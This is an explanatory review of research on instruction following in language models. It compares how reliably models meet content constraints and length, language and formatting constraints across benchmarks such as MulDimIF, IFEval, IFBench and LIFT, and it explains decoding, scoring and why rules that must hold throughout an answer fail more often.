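# Why language models follow content requirements better than length, language and formatting requirements

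## The claim, the kinds of constraint, and how a model writes an answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and writes text in reply. People usually add requirements to their question, such as mentioning a certain product, staying under a page, replying in French or using a table. Researchers call each requirement a constraint, and they call a model's ability to satisfy them instruction following. In tests, they have repeatedly found that models satisfy some kinds of constraint more reliably than others.

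Take this prompt: "Explain why the sky is blue. Include the word *atmósfera*, use at most 50 words, write only in Spanish, and return only a JSON object." (JSON is a notation for data that puts named fields inside curly brackets so that other software can read them.) Suppose a model returns the following:

> Sure! Here is the explanation you asked for, in Spanish and in JSON format:
>
> {"respuesta": "El cielo se ve azul porque la atmósfera dispersa la luz azul del sol mucho más que la luz roja, y esa luz dispersa llega a nuestros ojos desde todas las direcciones."}
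>
> I hope this helps! Let me know if you would like a longer version.

| Constraint | Whole answer | JSON object alone | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Includes "atmósfera" | pass | pass | The word appears once, which is enough |
| At most 50 words | fail (61 words) | pass (33 words) | The introduction and closing note add 28 words |
| Only Spanish | fail | pass | Both additions are in English |
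| Only JSON | fail | pass | Text stands outside the curly brackets |

The word counts follow the rule in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), which treats anything between two spaces as a word. The middle of the answer meets the requirements under that rule or any other sensible one. All three failures come from two lines of extra content. Extra content is any text that the prompt did not ask for, such as introductions, explanations, translations and closing offers.

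### The claim

*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models generally do well on content constraints but struggle with language and length constraints, "often producing additional content to improve naturalness at the cost of constraint violations".

The sentence summarizes a fairly large test. The researchers started from real requests on ShareGPT, a site where people post their chatbot conversations. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o add constraints to each request, one category at a time, and throw out contradictory combinations, such as a sentence entirely in lowercase that must also contain uppercase words. Six annotators then spent four weeks checking the 9,106 resulting prompts and the small programs that would grade the answers. The team kept 1,200 of the prompts as a test and ran 18 models on them, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen3, so the claim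 describes models from 2025 and earlier. (The first version of the paper, *A Multi-Dimensional Constraint Framework for Evaluating and Improving Instruction Following*, covered 19 models and has somewhat different averages.)

That test supports only half of the sentence, the comparison between categories, because the programs checked each constraint. The study didn't count how often answers contained extra content or how many violations that content caused, and it didn't test whether naturalness was a factor. The proposed cause is a reasonable conjecture, but it needs evidence from elsewhere. The sentence also leaves out formatting, which the study measured as a separate category.

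In the same passage, Ye and colleagues remark on the difficulty of "free-form constraints", meaning constraints that a user weaves into the prose of a request. They compared three ways of presenting the same kinds of rule: as numbered points after the question, in the running text (as in the sky prompt), or with three solved examples that obey rules of the same type. "Free-form" therefore describes how the user phrased the rule, whatever the rule is about. Other people use the phrase for rules on length, language and formatting. In *The Format Tax* (2026), a study of how much required formats reduce answer quality, a "freeform" answer is one with no required format. "Form constraint" is a less ambiguous name for a rule on length, language or formatting.

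### Kinds of constraint

A content constraint governs what the answer says or mentions, such as "include the word *atmósfera*" or "discuss only the economic causes of the war."

A form constraint governs how the answer is written, meaning its length, language or formatting. "Use at most 50 words" and "return only a JSON object" are both form constraints.

A semantic constraint is a requirement about meaning or manner that a simple program cannot check, such as "write for high school students" or "keep the persona of a tour guide".

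People mix all of these in practice. In *WILDIFEVAL*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) collected about 7,500 requests that users had typed into a public chatbot site and split them into 24,731 distinct constraints. The two most common types, things to include or avoid and topics to emphasize, were both about content. The researchers grouped length with format and structure as "form-related", which is close to the definition above.

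Other studies classify requirements differently, and the table shows how three of them classify the same four. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used test with 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. *SEIF* (2026) is a paper on training models to follow instructions.

| Requirement | Ye and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | *SEIF* |
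| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Include a given word | content | keywords | content |
| Write in lowercase only | language | change of case | morphological |
| Answer in a given language | language | language | pragmatic |
| Return JSON | format | detectable format | fundamental format |

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), a test built on mathematics problems, groups keywords and the language of the answer together as "lexical" constraints. *AGENTIF* (2025), which covers models working as agents, includes both the topic and the style of the answer under "semantic".

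Some of this is only labeling, but two of Ye and colleagues' choices change what their claim means. The first is what they count as a language constraint. Their list for generating prompts includes simplified or traditional characters for Chinese, and all capitals, initial capitals or all lowercase for English. Many of their sample prompts require a capital letter at the start of every word. A model that "struggles with language" in this study may have written good English with the wrong capitals, which is a different failure from answering a Spanish question in English.

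The second concerns content. A program had to be able to check every constraint in the study, so "content" there means required, repeated or banned keywords, fixed opening and closing markers, and punctuation. Good scores on it show that a model can get a given string into its answer, but not that the answer is accurate or stays on topic.

A few requirements sit on the border whatever scheme one adopts:

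- A banned word concerns what the answer mentions, so it counts as content, yet the model has to respect it in every sentence, as it would a rule about form.
- Capital letters leave the message untouched and apply to the whole text. They belong with form, though hardly under "language".
- A keyword at a fixed position, say as the tenth word, is half and half. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, treat it as a matter of precise control over the surface of the text. *SEIF* counts precise placement as part of content.

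The position case suggests that a constraint's difficulty may depend less on its category than on how much of the answer it applies to.

### How a model writes an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A common word like "the" is usually one token, while a longer or rarer word like "atmósfera" may take several. People set length limits in words, a different unit from the one the model works in.

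At each step the model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next step. Ye and colleagues used greedy decoding, which means picking the most probable token every time. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is a product of these steps:

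P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

Each factor depends only on earlier tokens, and in ordinary use the model cannot delete a token it has written. If the answer to the sky prompt opens with "Sure!", it violates the JSON constraint, and nothing the model writes afterwards can fix that.

One token in the vocabulary marks the end of the answer, and writing stops when the software picks it. The model has no separate setting for length, so an answer's length depends on when this token is picked. In the example, the end token should have come right after the closing curly bracket, but the software picked a different token and the closing note followed. Developers can set an external cap on the number of tokens, but a cap only cuts the text off, possibly in the middle of a sentence.

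They can also restrict which tokens the model can choose. *The Format Tax* describes grammar-constrained decoding, in which, at every step, software blocks the tokens that would break a given syntax. A JSON grammar would have prevented the answer from starting with "Sure!"

Training determines the probabilities in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, after which it can continue a document but is unreliable at answering a request. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people (or a model of their preferences) rate alternative answers, and training shifts the model towards the ones rated higher. This stage can affect the form of answers unintentionally. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2025) describes a bias in evaluation towards longer answers, which leads training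 to make models write more.

Some developers add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where a program scores each answer and the model is rewarded for passing. Ye and colleagues trained six models this way, using the number of constraints an answer satisfied as the reward. The program always counts the words in an answer, which a human rater may not do.

A reasoning model writes intermediate working before its final answer. It still produces one token at a time, but it can use the working to draft a sentence, count the words and try again. Xu and colleagues suggest that this room to plan and check may explain why reasoning helps with constraints. Tests such as the one by Ye and colleagues grade only the final answer, so an English draft in the working does not count against an answer in Spanish.

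### How researchers score an answer

For many constraints, a short program can check whether an answer passes or fails. Zhou and colleagues built IFEval entirely from such constraints. These checks are useful because they always give the same answer the same verdict and take almost no computation.

The verdict can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the case of a user who wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text make a plain text comparison fail. They therefore report a strict score on the answer as it stands and a loose score, which counts a constraint as satisfied if any of eight versions of the answer passes. One version is the unchanged answer, and the others remove the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. They remove the first and last lines to skip phrases like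 "Sure, here it is:" and "Hope it helps."

The sky answer passes one of its four constraints under the strict rule and all four under the loose one, because dropping its first and last lines leaves only the JSON object. The gap between the two scores therefore gives a rough hint of how many failures introductions and closing notes cause. It is imprecise because removing asterisks also raises the loose score, and because cutting a line can bring an answer that was too long under the limit.

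*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) lists several plainer errors in IFEval itself. One prompt required at least four "#" characters, but its checker accepted only the letters a to z. Another asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but its checker tested for fewer than six. The paper reports only a small number of flawed cases, and they are unlikely to explain a large gap between kinds of constraint.

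No short program can decide whether a text suits high school students, so researchers use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the prompt, the answer and one constraint, and outputs yes or no. Lior and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge for all their constraints, including length, which a program could have measured. Their length results therefore include any counting errors the judge made.

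Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same answers. Any two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of individual items, but much of that agreement would occur by chance because about 90% of items pass under any judge. After correction for chance, agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). Swapping judges changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average, although it hardly changed the ranking of the models. A difference of a few points between semantic constraints scored by a judge and form constraints scored by a program may therefore reflect only the choice of judge.

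Verdicts on individual constraints can be combined into two scores. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of individual constraints that answers satisfy, and the task-level pass rate is the share of prompts for which an answer satisfies every constraint. Xu and colleagues write the task verdict as the product of the constraint verdicts, each 0 or 1, so one failure makes it 0.

Papers use different names for these scores, which can be somewhat misleading. Zhou and colleagues use the terms instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, and by "strict" they mean that the answer is scored without trimming. Lior and colleagues use "strict" for the task-level score and "soft" for the share of constraints satisfied within each task.

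The two rates can differ widely. If a model satisfies each of four constraints 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it satisfies all four on 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of prompts. But failures are not independent when extra content causes several at once. The sky answer scores 25% at the constraint level and fails at the task level, and deleting two lines would raise its score to 100% and make it pass.

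## How often models obey each kind of constraint

How much better models do on content than on form varies across published tests. The gap ranges from almost none, for some kinds of form constraint, to more than 50 percentage points. Most of this variation comes from the rules researchers chose to test, so a score means little without knowing what those rules were.

### The widest gap

The newest test, from November 2026, also has the widest gap. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models released in 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and nine open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On average, the models satisfied 90.6% of semantic requirements and 37.5% of constraints checked by a program.

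The two figures come from separate sets of tasks. For the program-checked set, the researchers took requests from existing tests and had a model remove every output requirement. Another model then played the user and spread each task over four to ten messages, and the researchers added one to three constraints to the conversation. The model under test writes only the final reply, which must satisfy every constraint stated in the conversation. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 tried each task up to eight times, and the researchers discarded any task it never solved. After they balanced the mix of constraints, 1,245 tasks with 2,132 constraints remained.

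The semantic set has 1,471 tasks and 10,003 yes-or-no requirements, with a median of six per task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, modeling them on human-written examples from an earlier test, AdvancedIF. About a third of the tasks include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

| Model | Program-checked constraints satisfied | Semantic requirements satisfied | Gap in points |
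| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.6% | 92.9% | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 94.5% | 51 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 42.7% | 91.1% | 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.4% | 88.8% | 58 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.7% | 86.6% | 63 |
| Average of all 14 | 37.5% | 90.6% | 53 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap is half the size of Qwen3 32B's. This is partly because the researchers switched reasoning off for eight of the nine open-weight models, and reasoning helps considerably on the program-checked set.

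Two failures from the study illustrate the two sets. In the first, a user asked for a poem where the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the program rejected the poem. In the second, a system prompt set up a social media adviser called Pixel, who was supposed to admit that its knowledge of trends stopped in early 2023. When the user asked for the best hashtags of June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented its advice as fully up to date. It still met the other five requirements for that reply, which included a playful tone, at least one emoji and no disparaging remarks about competitors.

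Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the semantic tasks, determined which ones passed the filter and served as one of the three judges, so its first place on that set looks a little suspicious. But the other two judges, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, also ranked it first.

### Why the gap is so wide

This is only a rough comparison of content and form. The program-checked constraints come from IFBench, a test that Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2025 with 58 types of constraint that IFEval lacks. Developers had by then been training models on rules like IFEval's, and Pyatkin and colleagues wanted to test whether models could follow unfamiliar ones, so IFBench includes many rules that few users would think of.

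The hardest rule requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed all 369 of their combined attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 4 of 31 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 2. Removing those tasks raises a model's score by at most one point, so this rule alone doesn't explain the low average. But Xu and colleagues capped each type of constraint at 50 tasks and kept every task with a rare type, so the average reflects the variety of IFBench's rules more than how often people make such requests in real use.

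Some of the constraints are about content. One requires a set of keywords, each a given number of times, and another requires a keyword at an exact position. The researchers grouped their results by the family name that IFBench gives each rule:

| IFBench family | Average share satisfied |
| --- | --- |
| Format | 53.1% |
| Ratio | 51.7% |
| Count | 41.4% |
| Words | 33.4% |
| Repeat | 23.6% |
| Custom | 21.5% |
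| Sentence | 19.7% |

The family names are loose (the poem's rule about last and first words belongs to "words"). Still, the models on average satisfied formatting rules more often than those in any other family, which suggests that a rule isn't hard simply because it concerns form. Individual models also varied widely. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B satisfied about 32% of the formatting rules, while Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 73%.

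Answers can satisfy some of the semantic requirements by accident. Most advice about hashtags would avoid insulting competitors even if nobody had asked for that, but almost no poem links its sentences through repeated words unless someone requests it. A fair comparison would subtract the share of answers that pass when the rule is missing from the prompt, and the study doesn't report that share.

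There is better evidence inside the semantic set itself. Programs decided 2,044 of its 10,003 items, checking ordinary things such as word counts, format markers and required phrases, while LLM judges decided the other 7,959. Xu and colleagues don't give a separate pass rate for the program-checked items, but their totals put a floor under it. Suppose that the models had satisfied every one of the judged items. To reach 90.6% overall, they would still have needed this share of the program-checked ones:

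(0.906 × 10,003 − 7,959) / 2,044 ≈ 54%

About 90% of judged items passed, which implies a rate of roughly 93% for the program-checked items. That estimate is rough because a small change in the judged rate moves it by several points, and because the items test required phrases as well as form. Even so, the floor of 54% is well above the 37.5% that the same models achieved on IFBench's rules. Whether a rule is ordinary or strange evidently matters much more than whether a program can check it, and explains most of the 53-point gap.

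### How far to trust the judges

The semantic scores also depend on the choice of judge, which shifts a model's score by 7.1 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge, passing 68.1% of tasks on average, against 64.3% for GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% for GPT-5.5. Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT-OSS 120B, which was also among the models tested, favored itself. It scored itself 2.8 points higher than the other judges did, but it also scored two unrelated weak models higher by at least as much.

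Any two of the three judges agreed on at least 94% of items, so the choice of judge can explain little of the 53-point gap. All three could still make the same mistakes, and comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal that.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead compared LLM judges with people in *IF-RewardBench*. They collected 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models, and had students mark whether each answer followed each constraint, except where an existing program could decide. They then used the F1 score to measure how well the judges reproduced those labels. F1 combines the share of true cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

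| Judge | F1 on constraints followed | F1 on constraints violated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |

The best judge comes close to people at recognizing compliance but is further behind at detecting violations, and the weaker judges are very poor at detecting them. Wen and colleagues also found that judges did better on numerical and format rules, which have fairly explicit standards, than on rules about style and situation, where they fell furthest short of human performance. The semantic set consists largely of style and situation rules. If its judges overlooked violations, then 90.6% is too high, but Xu and colleagues report no comparison with human readers that would show by how much.

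### The survey behind the claim

Ye and colleagues, whose 2025 survey is the source of the claim, avoided this problem by using programs to check everything. Their results are now dated, since the models they tested range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the Qwen3 family from 2025. They list 18 models, but only 15 are distinct, because three Qwen3 models appear both with and without reasoning.

The researchers divided the 1,200 test prompts equally among four levels of difficulty. Prompts at the lowest level have one or two constraints from a single category, and those at the highest have four to eight from all four categories. The test contains 1,175 constraints on content, 1,210 on format, 1,101 on length and 694 on language.

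The paper lists scores for each model without averaging them by category. Averaged over the 18 rows, they come out like this:

| Category | Average | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | 86% | 80% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B) | 89% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Format | 77% | 50% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B) | 85% (GPT-4o mini) |
| Language | 76% | 43% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 92% (Qwen3 14B with reasoning) |
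| Length | 68% | 50% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 76% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Every model in the study scored higher on content than on length, and even the lowest content score was higher than the best length score. Length was the weakest category in 13 of the 18 rows.

The language average is misleading because four models with scores between 43% and 49% pull it down: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, and the version of that Llama model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. The remaining 14 rows average nearly the same on language (85%) as on content (87%). Six of those rows have higher scores on language than on content: four Qwen3 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the 70B version of the DeepSeek-trained Llama. Qwen3 14B with reasoning, for example, scored 92% on language and 88% on content.

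Ye and colleagues do not break down this category, which covers both capital letters and Chinese script, so it is uncertain which rules those four models broke. Because their scores are so similar, all four may be failing the same kind of rule nearly every time, perhaps the one requiring a capital at the start of each word, but this is a guess.

Format falls in between. No model scored higher on format than on content, but some came very close. GPT-4o mini scored 84.6% on format and 85.7% on content. Claude 3.5 Haiku's format score was within two points of its content score, even though it did so poorly on language.

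The content scores vary surprisingly little, from 80% to 89%, across models of very different ability. Even a small model can usually work in a required keyword, which is most of what this category tests. Llama 3.1 offers a direct comparison of sizes:

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Improvement in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | 80.1% | 86.6% | 7 |
| Format | 64.7% | 73.7% | 9 |
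| Length | 49.6% | 65.7% | 16 |
| Language | 44.3% | 80.9% | 37 |

The larger model obeys every kind of constraint more often than the smaller one, but it improves most on the kinds the smaller one obeyed least. Gaps between kinds of constraint will therefore tend to be wider in small or old models than in large ones.

How a user phrases the constraints also matters. Across the 18 rows, answers satisfied every constraint on 63% of prompts that included solved examples, 57% of those with numbered rules, and 52% of those with the rules written into the prose. That 11-point range is slightly larger than the average difference between content and format constraints. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts whole prompts and the second counts single constraints.

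### Twenty-one constraints, one at a time

Category averages can depend heavily on a single rule. This is easy to see in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), which reports a score for each of 21 constraints. The team ran its tests in November 2025 on seven models that were already fairly old: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, DeepSeek-R1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

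The researchers work at Capital One, a bank, and their constraints resemble a company's house rules. They asked for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos about eight products, using 4,000 prompts with one to 20 rules each. Programs checked the rules on formatting, vocabulary and sentences, and GPT-4o mini judged the rest.

| Category | Example | Average of the seven models |
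| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntactic | Sentences of at most 25 words | 98% |
| Semantic | Keep a given tone | 96% |
| Business and legal | No unsupported superlatives | 90% |
| Lexical | Include given keywords | 88% |
| Formatting | Organize the body into lists using only dashes | 86% |

Formatting comes last, as the claim would lead one to expect, but one rule is responsible. These are the scores for organizing the text into lists with dashes:

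| Model | Dash-list score |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.07 |

Without this rule, the average for formatting would be 91%, above the average for vocabulary. Scores on it can't simply reflect general ability, because Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models here, scored far above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Purpura and colleagues suggest that models interpret or prioritize this kind of formatting rule differently. Their program counts the lines that begin with a dash, so a list with asterisks would also fail.

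In the same data, models followed several form constraints more reliably than keyword constraints. Every model scored at least 97% on returning JSON and over 99% on keeping sentences short. Scores ranged from 88% to 99% on including given keywords and from 75% to over 99% on avoiding given keywords. One of the worst results was on a content constraint: models avoided unsupported superlatives such as "best" and "greatest" only 66% to 79% of the time. This is understandable in marketing copy, which is full of superlatives, and it suggests that a content constraint becomes hard when it goes against the way such texts usually read.

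The models also struggled with readability. They had to write text that scored 70 to 80 on the Flesch scale, which rates how easy a text is to read, and they managed it between 42% and 81% of the time. For nearly all the models, Purpura and colleagues found a negative correlation between hitting this target and using the required keywords, presumably because the keywords were often long words. In cases like this, a content constraint makes a form constraint harder to meet, but the failure is counted as a failure of form.

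The scoring in this study was lenient. The programs could award partial credit, and a score of half or more counted as a pass. An answer could pass the rule on short sentences with half of its sentences too long, and a JSON object could pass with a small syntax error. For semantic rules, GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 0 to 10, and a 5, which the judge's instructions defined as "neutral", was enough to pass. This makes scores close to 100% less informative, particularly for rules such as "avoid contradictions" and "have a clear purpose", which any competent email would probably satisfy anyway. The judge agreed with two human experts on 82% and 83% of a sample of 250 answers, while the experts agreed with each other on 94%.

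### Newer models

Few results by category are available for more recent models. The best source is *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3.

Each task asks for a document on a given topic, and most tasks supply an outline and attach constraints to particular sections. In one example, a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships must have a history section in German that uses the word "tournament" at least three times, explains how the championships began and discusses their significance. A content constraint here can therefore require the text to cover a subject, which is much closer to the everyday meaning of content than the keywords in the survey by Ye and colleagues. A program can't check that kind of constraint, so an LLM judge, Gemma 4 31B, does it instead. The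 judge reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels.

The strongest models scored close to the maximum on content, on following the outline and on the number of emoji. Their results varied most on lists, tables, code snippets and letter case. On code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 0.98, while three other leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model, scored lower than the strongest models on lists and tables. Goldstein and colleagues don't include the language of the answer among the constraints where results varied most.

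So a difference between content and some kinds of form persisted in 2026, even with a more demanding definition of content, but it had become uneven across models. One model may be excellent at tables and mediocre at code snippets, while another with the same average may be the reverse. Goldstein and colleagues describe this as a difference of shape. It fits the dash-list scores, where only particular models were weak.

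In one contrary result, the performance of GPT-5 nano, a small model, fell more when the researchers added judged constraints, which concern content, than when they added program-checked ones. If that holds for other small models, content requirements are easy for them only when there are few constraints of that kind.

The eight large models in the study's main comparison scored lower on constraints that applied to the whole document than on constraints attached to single sections. They averaged between 0.60 and 0.84 on the whole-document constraints, despite having far fewer of them to satisfy, and between 0.86 and 0.96 on the single-section ones.

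### Where the older tests stand

Researchers had noticed the pattern before the survey by Ye and colleagues. In 2024, Yiwei Qin and colleagues published InFoBench, which breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements and sorts them into five types. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports that models tested on InFoBench failed most often on constraints involving numbers and on linguistic constraints. Those models date from 2024 or earlier. The weakness with numbers agrees with the later results on length.

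Xu and colleagues, citing developers' reports from 2024 and 2025, describe leading models as nearly perfect on IFEval. Ye and colleagues ran IFEval on several of their models. Under strict scoring, Qwen3 14B with reasoning satisfied 91% of the constraints, and it satisfied every constraint on 87% of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 79% and 71%.

The Qwen3 model that scored 91% on IFEval, where most constraints concern form, scored only 72% on length in the survey. It probably did better on IFEval because models are familiar with that kind of constraint. IFEval has been public since 2023, and both Goldstein and colleagues and Xu and colleagues note that developers train models on similar constraints that a program can check. High IFEval scores therefore show that models can learn particular form constraints very well, but they are weaker evidence that models will follow a constraint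 a user has just made up.

IFBench was meant to measure that, and scores on it have risen too. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an undated page from a company that tests models independently, lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, then Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on it with reasoning off. These models satisfied every constraint on 28% (Qwen3.5 4B) to 51% (Gemma 4 31B) of the prompts. The two sources cover different models and may score answers differently. But the leading scores show that some current models can follow IFBench's strange rules most of the time, at least when the rules are given in a single message.

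### Which parts of the claim survive

Models from 2025 and earlier follow keyword constraints well, as do the leading models of 2026 with requirements to cover a subject. Models do not follow content constraints well when these require precision, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, or go against the conventions of a genre.

The claim about length is the best supported of the comparisons because it held for every model in the survey. But the survey is old, and none of the studies of newer models reports a separate score for ordinary length limits, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

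Only four of the models did badly on language requirements, and capital letters may have been the reason. Letter case was still among the most variable constraints for leading models in late 2026, so it is safer to say that some models struggle with capital letters than that models struggle with language requirements in general. These tests barely measure whether models answer in the wrong language. Some models also follow some layout requirements less well than content requirements.

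IFEval's loose scoring, which allows an extra line at the start or end of an answer, made only a modest difference. For the six model configurations that Ye and colleagues tested this way, between 13% and 21% of the prompts that had failed under strict scoring passed under loose scoring. In the IFBench results reported by Xu and colleagues, the share was at most 10%. Loose scoring doesn't account for extra content in the middle of an answer or for an introduction of several lines. But the small gains suggest that stray greetings and sign-offs are not the main reason models break rules.

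## Requirements met once and requirements that must hold throughout

A model meets the requirement "include the word *atmósfera*" as soon as it writes the word, whatever it writes afterwards. It has to follow "write only in Spanish" in every sentence, because a single English sentence breaks it for the whole response. This difference exists however well the model understands the two requirements, so it could explain part of why models follow content requirements better than length, language and formatting requirements.

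Rules about length depend on a running total, and they don't all behave alike:

| Requirement | Before the model writes anything | What changes that | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Include "atmósfera" | not yet met | the word appears | met for good |
| At least 50 words | not yet met | the 50th word | met for good |
| Only Spanish | met so far | an English word | broken for good |
| No commas | met so far | a comma | broken for good |
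| At most 50 words | met so far | the 51st word | broken for good |
| Exactly 50 words | not yet met | the 50th word | met only if the answer stops there |
| Only a JSON object | not yet met | the closing bracket | met only if the answer stops there |

A minimum length therefore behaves like a required keyword, and a maximum behaves like a ban. An exact length is the most demanding, because the model must choose the end token at exactly one point. "Only a JSON object" requires both that every token fit the syntax and that the answer stop as soon as the object is complete.

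### Two illustrations

The numbers here are invented. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, and each has a 30% chance of using a required keyword. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Now suppose an answer has 300 words, and at each word there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of slipping into another language. The chance of no slip at all is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

A keyword only has to appear once, so the answer nearly always passes even though most of its sentences don't contain the keyword. About a quarter of answers fail the language requirement, even though the language is right 99.9% of the time, because that requirement must hold throughout the answer.

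Longer answers widen the difference. With twenty sentences the keyword appears 99.9% of the time, while with 600 words the language rule holds only 55% of the time. So extra content can help an answer meet a requirement that only has to be met once, but it can only make it harder to follow a rule that covers the whole text or sets a maximum.

Both calculations assume, unrealistically, that every sentence or word is equally likely to break the requirement and that one slip doesn't change the chance of another.

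### Banned words, endings and lists of points

Avoiding a banned word is often almost as easy for a language model as including a required one, even though the ban applies to the whole answer and the required word need appear only once. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave GPT-4o one instruction at a time. It included required keywords 98% of the time, avoided banned words 95% of the time and never used a comma when commas were banned. It wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time.

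The ban is easy to follow because most answers have few places where the banned word would naturally come up. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured what happens at those places in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, Rana recorded how likely the model was to give the expected word, then told it not to use that word and sampled 16 answers. The model used the banned word in 5% of samples when its probability without the ban was under 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was 0.8 or more.

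So models are most likely to break a rule in the parts of an answer where it conflicts with what they would otherwise write. This would explain why the models that Purpura and colleagues tested often failed to keep superlatives out of marketing copy.

A requirement that must be met only once can also be fragile if it must be met at a fixed place. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took rules from IFEval and added a second task to the prompt, such as an arithmetic problem. With one arithmetic problem added, the share of answers that ended with a required phrase fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 points each for o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance with bans on words did not fall for any model, and compliance with the ban on commas fell only for DeepSeek-V3.1, by 11 points. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the individual figures are uncertain,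 but the contrast is large. Unlike a keyword, which can go almost anywhere, a closing phrase must come at the end, after hundreds of tokens about something else.

A model meets the requirement "Cover all five points" only if it covers every one of them. If it covers each point 95% of the time, independently, it covers all five only 77% of the time. Even strong models fail to meet all such requirements when there are many. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2025 test that asked 20 models to write a business report using every word on a list of up to 500. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

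### Thirty-six constraints, one to twelve at a time

Mariya Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation, published in August 2026 in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, covers all these kinds of rule. Its 4,527 prompts each ask for a short text that meets one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types. One example asks for an essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The evaluation tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used programs to make all 369,753 verdicts.

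| Constraint | Kind | Pass rate alone | Pass rate over all prompts | Partial-credit gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a given word | throughout | 98% | 90% | 10 |
| Use no digits | throughout | 99% | 83% | 16 |
| Include all the given words | once for each word | 98% | 80% | 2 |
| Bullet list with a set number of items | total | 99% | 67% | 3 |
| Exact number of sentences | total | 100% | 54% | 20 |
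| Avoid a given letter | throughout | 47% | 51% | 49 |
| Keep every word within a length range | throughout | 82% | 47% | 50 |
| Exact number of paragraphs | total | 100% | 40% | 20 |
| Never repeat a word | throughout | 47% | 28% | 50 |

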